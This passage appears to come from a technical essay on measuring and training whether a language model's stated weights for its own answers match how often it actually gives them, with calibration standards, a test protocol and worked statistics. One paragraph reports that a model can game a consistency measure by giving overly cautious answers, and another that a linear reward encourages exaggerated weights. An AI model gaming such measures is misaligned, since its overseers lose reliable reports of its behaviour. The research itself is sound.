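φ = −(c − ā)²

where ā is the share of the N answers that are correct. For the model that names Edinburgh as the capital of Scotland in 90 runs and Glasgow in ten, the best value of c is 0.9. By contrast, Damani and colleagues ask for confidence after the model has answered, so the ideal would be 1 after "Edinburgh" and 0 after "Glasgow". In both cases the trainer needs to know the right answer, and the result is a forecast of accuracy.

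A small change makes the objective apply to stated weights and removes the need for correct answers. Let p_i be the model's weight for answer i, including a weight for "other", and let q̂_i be the share of N separate runs of the direct prompt that give that answer. The average quadratic score is

φ = −(1 − 2 Σ_i p_i q̂_i + Σ_i p_i²)

The trainer can apply this reward only to the text that contains the stated weights and treat the sampled answers as fixed data. If the reward also trained the answers, it would favour predictable ones, and the trainer would need to use the score gap, corrected for sampling error, instead. Rewarding only the stated weights may still change the answers, because the same parameters produce both, so the trainer has to keep drawing new samples during training.

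The choice of φ matters as much here as in any other use of scoring rules. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that their descriptions of their behaviour predict what they do, using a score that is higher for correct predictions. For stated weights, rewarding a model by the weight it assigned to whichever answer it then gives is the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration.

A mismatch can also disappear because the behaviour changes. In an example from *Self-CTRL*, a model complies with a request that its stated rule says it should refuse. Training can fix this either by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule. For sampling frequencies, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, developed a way to change the behaviour. The prompt specifies a distribution, and training adjusts how often the model gives each answer. In a group of sampled answers, each answer x receives

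2 × (target probability of x − share of the other answers equal to x)

If the target for red is 0.4 and 70% of the other answers are red, a red answer receives −0.6, so training makes red less likely. The count leaves out the answer being scored, because including it would push the model towards fewer different answers.

Before training, a small Qwen2.5 model gave heads a probability of 67.8% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. After training, it gave heads 4.1%. On kinds of distribution that weren't in the training data, the median total variation distance was still 0.38 above what a perfect sampler would have. If a trainer used the colour model's own stated weights as the target, this method would train it to say red 40% of the time.

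Pres and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in useless ways, such as by giving answers too cautious to conflict. They suggest adding ordinary rewards for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far training can move the model from its earlier version. For stated weights, training could apply this limit to the direct prompt by penalising any change in how often the model gives each answer.

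## What a calibrated self-report would be and how to test for one

Training a model until its stated weights agree with its sampling frequencies requires a definition of agreement, and researchers haven't settled on one. The table proposes a new list of six standards, roughly from weakest to strongest. Its parts come from work on forecasting and language models, but no published study has applied them together to a model's weights for its own answers.

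| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Coherence | The weights, with one for "other", add up to 1, and an answer's total stays the same when the list splits it into parts |
| 2. Ranking | Answers that the model gives more often have higher weights |
| 3. Calibration across prompts | Over many prompts, answers with a weight of w appear on average in a share w of runs |
| 4. Match on each prompt | Every weight is close to that answer's sampling frequency |
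| 5. Match under changes | The weights stay close when the prompt or temperature changes |
| 6. Advantage over outsiders | The weights are closer to the frequencies than forecasts by others with the same information |

Weights that match the frequencies on every prompt also meet the first three standards. But weights can rank well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two formulas that doctors use to predict heart disease. One ranked patients very slightly better but overestimated their risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, that formula would select almost twice as many men as the well-calibrated one, which would select 110 in every 1,000.

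The sixth standard compares forecasters, so a model can meet it and fail the fourth if its weights are poor but the other forecasters' weights are worse.

### Calibration without information

Suppose every prompt has five possible answers and the model always writes 0.2 beside each. The five sampling frequencies add up to 1 on every prompt, so they average 0.2 whatever the model answers, and the weights are perfectly calibrated. But they are useless as a self-report, because a program with no access to the model could produce them. If the model always gives the first answer, their total variation distance from its behaviour is 0.8.

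Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, found the same weakness in a model's confidence that it will answer correctly. They gave models several versions of each problem with different evidence, such as a patient's history alone or the history with a scan. The squared error of the confidence then splits into the error in the average confidence for each problem and the error in how confidence changes from version to version, which calibration does not limit.

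The error splits the same way when temperature varies. In the colour example, the model answers red in 91% of runs at a temperature of 0.5, 70% at 1 and 52% at 2. If it writes 0.71 for red at all three settings, it is perfectly calibrated across them, because 0.71 is the average of the three frequencies. The first part of the error is then zero, and the second is 0.025, the variance of the frequencies.

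Li and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence follows the evidence by correlating changes in its confidence with changes in its success rate. When Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, wrote its confidence as a number, the correlation was 0.25 on emergency-room diagnoses and 0.41 on questions that combine several facts. They then trained the model's probability of choosing "answer now" over "seek more information" to match its success rate. Using this probability as the measure of confidence, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.63.

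They also measured the average difference between the two changes, which can favour confidence that barely changes. On the diagnoses, new evidence usually changed Kimi's success rate by 0.1 or less, and the written numbers did slightly better than the trained confidence. A test of the fifth standard should therefore report both measures.

The fifth standard also requires weights to stay put when the frequencies do, like the weight for urgent care in the reworded medical prompt.

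### Why a tester can demand a match on each prompt

Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration for medical predictions. The strictest, which they call "utopic", requires the predicted risk to be right for every possible combination of patient characteristics. A tester can check a language model on a single prompt by sending that prompt 100 times and counting the answers, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient 100 times and count the outcomes.

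*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to redefine what a model's confidence should match. It compares the confidence with the share of correct answers over 100 runs of the question, rather than with whether one sampled answer is correct. The two can differ greatly. For example, a model got some questions wrong in one run that it nearly always got right.

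Their results also show why the settings have to stay fixed. When they lowered the temperature of GPT-OSS-20B from 1 to 0.25, its average accuracy on trivia questions rose only from 65.1% to 65.7%. But on individual questions, the share of correct answers changed by about 14 percentage points (root mean square), and sampling noise can explain at most a quarter of the squared change. Yang and colleagues' description of the target as stable across temperatures is true of the average and mostly true of the ranking of questions, but it isn't accurate enough for weights that are supposed to match each prompt.

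### Better than what an outsider could do

Song and colleagues compare a model that judges its temperature from its own text with a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer, which anyone else could read too. A model might also draft ten answers in its reasoning, count them and report each answer's share as its weight. Those weights might be accurate, but an outsider could have learned as much by running the direct prompt ten times. The compute counted for a self-report should therefore include any reasoning that precedes it.

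One way to apply this condition, also proposed here, is to express the accuracy of a self-report as a number of runs. Setting the average squared error of frequencies estimated from k runs, (1 − Σ_i q_i²)/k, equal to the quadratic score gap g of the stated weights gives

k = (1 − Σ_i q_i²) / g

A user who can afford more than k runs for the price of the weighted list would do better to count answers.

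The sixth standard needs several outside forecasters, including a near-copy of the model, and they should all know which model they are forecasting. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters gave their highest weight to the same airport for only 30% of imaginary travellers. Even a larger model from the same family can therefore be easy to beat if it is asked only about itself.

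Another useful forecaster uses only the prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict labels computed from their own internal activity. The labels described whether a model relied on its own knowledge (for example, that Paris is the capital of France) or on a false statement in the prompt (that the capital is Rome). Gemma 3 27B had predicted one set of three labels with 48% accuracy. A simple classifier given only word representations for "France" and "Rome" reached 57%. For stated weights, the equivalent would be a small classifier that learns from other prompts how often the model gives its most frequent answer.

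Even if a model beat all these forecasters, that would not show that it monitors itself. Singh and colleagues argue that a report can depend on a model's internal states without representing them. A model uses its internal states to label a film review as positive, for example, but this is not usually considered introspection. Someone who only needs a good forecast can ignore the distinction.

### A protocol

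The following procedure, again a proposal, tests one prompt:

1. Write down the direct prompt and fix the model version, system instructions, temperature, top-p, reasoning setting and order of any options.
2. Write a rule for which replies count as the same answer, with an "other" category for the rest.
3. In a new conversation, ask for the weights with a question that names the target.
4. Repeat that request in about 20 separate conversations.
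5. Send the direct prompt in many further conversations that contain no weights.
6. Apply the grouping rule to the replies and to the listed answers, then compare them.

For the colour prompt, the question in step 3 could be: "Suppose 1,000 new conversations each contain only the message 'Name a colour', at temperature 1. What percentage of your answers would be red, what percentage blue, what percentage green, and what percentage anything else?" The tester can instead let the model choose which colours to include, which also tests whether it can list its own common answers.

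Herbold and Lemmerich ask analysts to state which parts of the process they hold fixed and which they vary. A tester could legitimately vary the wording of the direct prompt between runs, but would then have to ask about the average over those wordings.

Steps 3 and 5 use separate conversations so that the weights can't influence the answers.

Dixon fixes the groups of equivalent phrases in advance and puts language that matches no group in its own category. A tester who chose the groups after seeing the results could make the weights look more accurate, because merging groups never increases the total variation distance. In the colour example, counting red and blue as one answer reduces the distance from 0.30 to 0.20.

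Exact matching is enough for short answers from a fixed list. For diagnoses in free text, Li and colleagues used another model as a judge and told it to accept synonyms and abbreviations but not broader categories of disease. The judge has to apply the same rule to the weighted list, so that "crimson" and "red" don't count as one answer in the runs and two in the list.

Refusals and garbled replies belong in "other" or in a category of their own. Arabi and colleagues left such replies out of their measured frequencies and reported their rate separately, which suits a test of how well a model samples from a given distribution. In a test of self-reports, leaving them out would distort the frequencies that the model's stated weights are compared with. If a model answers red in 63% of runs and refuses in 10%, leaving out the refusals raises the figure for red to 70%.

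Repeating the request shows how much the weights vary between replies. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* made 20 separate requests for weights on 300 airports. For a traveller from Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B gave some weight to 19 airports in its first reply and to 32 across all 20 replies, even though those requests used a temperature of only 0.2. The five highest-weighted airports were much more stable than the rest.

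Averaging the replies can hide their errors. Suppose half of the colour model's lists give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other half give 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average list is still 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with a gap of 0.14, but the average gap of the individual lists is 0.16, which is what a user who asks once should expect. The extra 0.02 is the variance between replies.

*Hearsay or Fact?* cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that models' stated confidence is mostly a multiple of 5%. Rounding to the nearest 5% adds only about 0.0002 to the squared error of a typical weight, but it can give a weight of 0 to an answer that appears in 2% of runs.

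### How many runs

If an answer has a true frequency q, the share f observed in n independent runs has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). For q = 0.2 and 100 runs, this is 0.04, so the 95% range extends about 8 percentage points either way. The standard error is largest at q = 0.5, where a 95% range of 5 points either way takes about 385 runs and a range of 1 point takes about 9,600.

Sampling noise also adds to the measured score gap, and the correction given earlier comes from the following steps. Let w be the stated weight. Since w − f = (w − q) − (f − q), and f − q is zero on average, the squared difference has an average of

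E(w − f)² = (w − q)² + q(1 − q)/n

The tester wants only the first term, but doesn't know q and so can't calculate the second directly. Replacing q with f gives a slightly low answer, because f varies around q:

E[f(1 − f)] = q(1 − q) × (n − 1)/n

Dividing f(1 − f) by n − 1 instead of n therefore gives the noise term exactly, on average. The corrected estimate for each answer is

(w − f)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

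For f = 0.2 and 100 runs, the correction is 0.0016. Added over all three colours, it is about 0.005, which hardly affects the stated weights' gap of 0.14. But a report of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 has a true gap of 0.005, and without the correction that gap would appear nearly twice as large. A corrected estimate can be negative. Testers should keep the negative values when they average over prompts, because replacing them with zero would bring back the bias.

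As Yang and colleagues point out, the correction doesn't change which of two forecasters does better on the same runs, because it subtracts the same amount from both scores.

Total variation distance has no equally simple correction. Arabi and colleagues subtract the distance that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws, which is about 0.046 for the colour frequencies and 100 runs. This works for perfect weights but is too favourable to bad ones. The stated weights would show a distance of about 0.30 even with 100 runs, because their errors are much larger than the noise. Subtracting would reduce that to about 0.25, so raising the number of runs is safer.

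Calibration error calculated in groups has a similar problem. If ten independent events each have a 50% chance of happening and are forecast at 50%, the share that happen still differs from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves that if the groups become narrower as the data grow, so that the number of cases in each stays limited, the measured error of perfectly calibrated forecasts never falls to zero.

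With enough runs, almost any report in round numbers will fail a test for an exact match. The tester should therefore choose a tolerance in advance, such as a total variation distance of 0.05, and do enough runs to tell whether the report is within it.

Conclusions about a model also depend on the number of prompts. Yang and colleagues found that 100 runs per question were enough to reliably rank methods of estimating confidence. After about 100 runs per prompt, adding new prompts is usually more useful than adding runs. The margin of error should be calculated from the variation between prompts.

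### Rare outputs

If an answer has frequency r, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.001, this chance falls below 5% at n = 2,995. If the answer never appears in about 3,000 runs, its frequency is therefore below 0.1% with 95% confidence. After n runs without the answer, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 3/n.

The ordinary standard error is useless here because it is zero when the observed share is zero. For direct sampling, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals, which remain sensible in this case. For no occurrences in 3,000 runs, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.13%. The upper end is slightly above 0.1% because the interval allows for errors in both directions.

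Spreading the runs over many prompts gives a weaker result. If a harmful answer never appears in 30 runs of each of 100 prompts, its average frequency over those prompts is probably below 0.1%, but its frequency on any single prompt could still be close to 10%.

*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often a model gives a rare answer. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that gives the answer more often, then multiplies each result by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Suppose an answer appears in 1 of every 10,000 runs of the original and in 20% of runs of the altered version, so its ratio is 0.0005. About 200 of 1,000 altered runs will contain it, and the estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 6% of that value. Direct sampling would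 take about 2.5 million runs to be as precise.

Dorman and colleagues used a more elaborate form of this method on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to models whose developers withhold them.

The question put to the model must also work for rare outputs. Asking "in how many of 100,000 conversations?" keeps the model from rounding to the nearest 5%, so the logarithmic rule can score a forecast of 10 differently from one of 1,000.

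### A verdict on the colour example

Suppose the tester runs the direct prompt 1,000 times and gets 700 reds, 200 blues and 100 greens. The model's lists average 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A second model, which has seen the first one's answers to other prompts, forecasts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last column of the table shows how many runs would give an equally accurate estimate.

| Forecast | Red | Blue | Green | Quadratic gap | Total variation distance | Equivalent runs |
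|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 2 |
| Model's stated weights | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Second model's forecast | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 23 |
| Stated weights after correction | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 69 |

The stated weights add up to 1, so they pass the simplest test of coherence. They rank red first but give blue and green the same weight, although blue is twice as common. Taken together with the weights for the earlier fruit prompt, they are perfectly calibrated, but they clearly don't match the frequencies on this prompt. If the true frequencies were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the total variation distance in 1,000 runs would average about 0.02, and a distance of 0.30 would practically never occur.

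If the model gives the same weights when the question specifies a different temperature, it also fails the fifth standard. It does worse than the second model here, but a tester would need many prompts to show that it does worse in general.

The model's list removes about a third of the error of equal weights, but it is worth only three one-word answers.

The last row shows how the weights could still be useful. Suppose the tester found on other prompts that the model's weights lie 80% of the way from its true frequencies to equal shares. Reversing this shift gives (0.4 − 0.8/3)/0.2, or 0.67, for red and 0.17 for each of the other two. These numbers are far more accurate, even though blue and green remain tied. The accurate forecast comes from the tester and the model together, so it doesn't make the model's own report calibrated. The tester also has to learn the correction from different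 prompts, just as analysts use seed questions to decide how far to trust an expert.

### Reports about a different target

One could object that 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 was never a forecast of the model's own answers. A person asked for colours with probabilities would probably think of how common or popular the colours are, and a model's weights may reflect the same thing. Huang and colleagues found that the distributions models state tend to be closer to human behaviour than the distributions of their repeated answers. Training such a model to match its stated weights to its own narrow range of answers could make the weights less useful for simulating a survey or writing varied stories.

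The objection is right about prompts that ask only for "a probability". But stated weights that don't match the model's own sampling frequencies may not describe anything else accurately either. Arabi and colleagues tested a small Qwen2.5 model that could usually name a requested distribution and its parameters correctly. When it wrote out the probabilities, their median total variation distance from that distribution was 0.71, about the same as for its samples.

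The tester can specify which distribution the weights should describe by asking three separate questions about the same prompt: how often the model would give each answer, how often adults would, and how often each answer occurs in text. On prompts where the true distributions differ, the stated weights should differ in the same direction. If the model answers 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 every time, its weights don't depend on which question was asked, even if they match one of the distributions.

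Some models might be able to report their own frequencies, but do so accurately only when the question explicitly asks for them. The objection also doesn't excuse the poor results of models that researchers asked directly about their own rates of behaviour.
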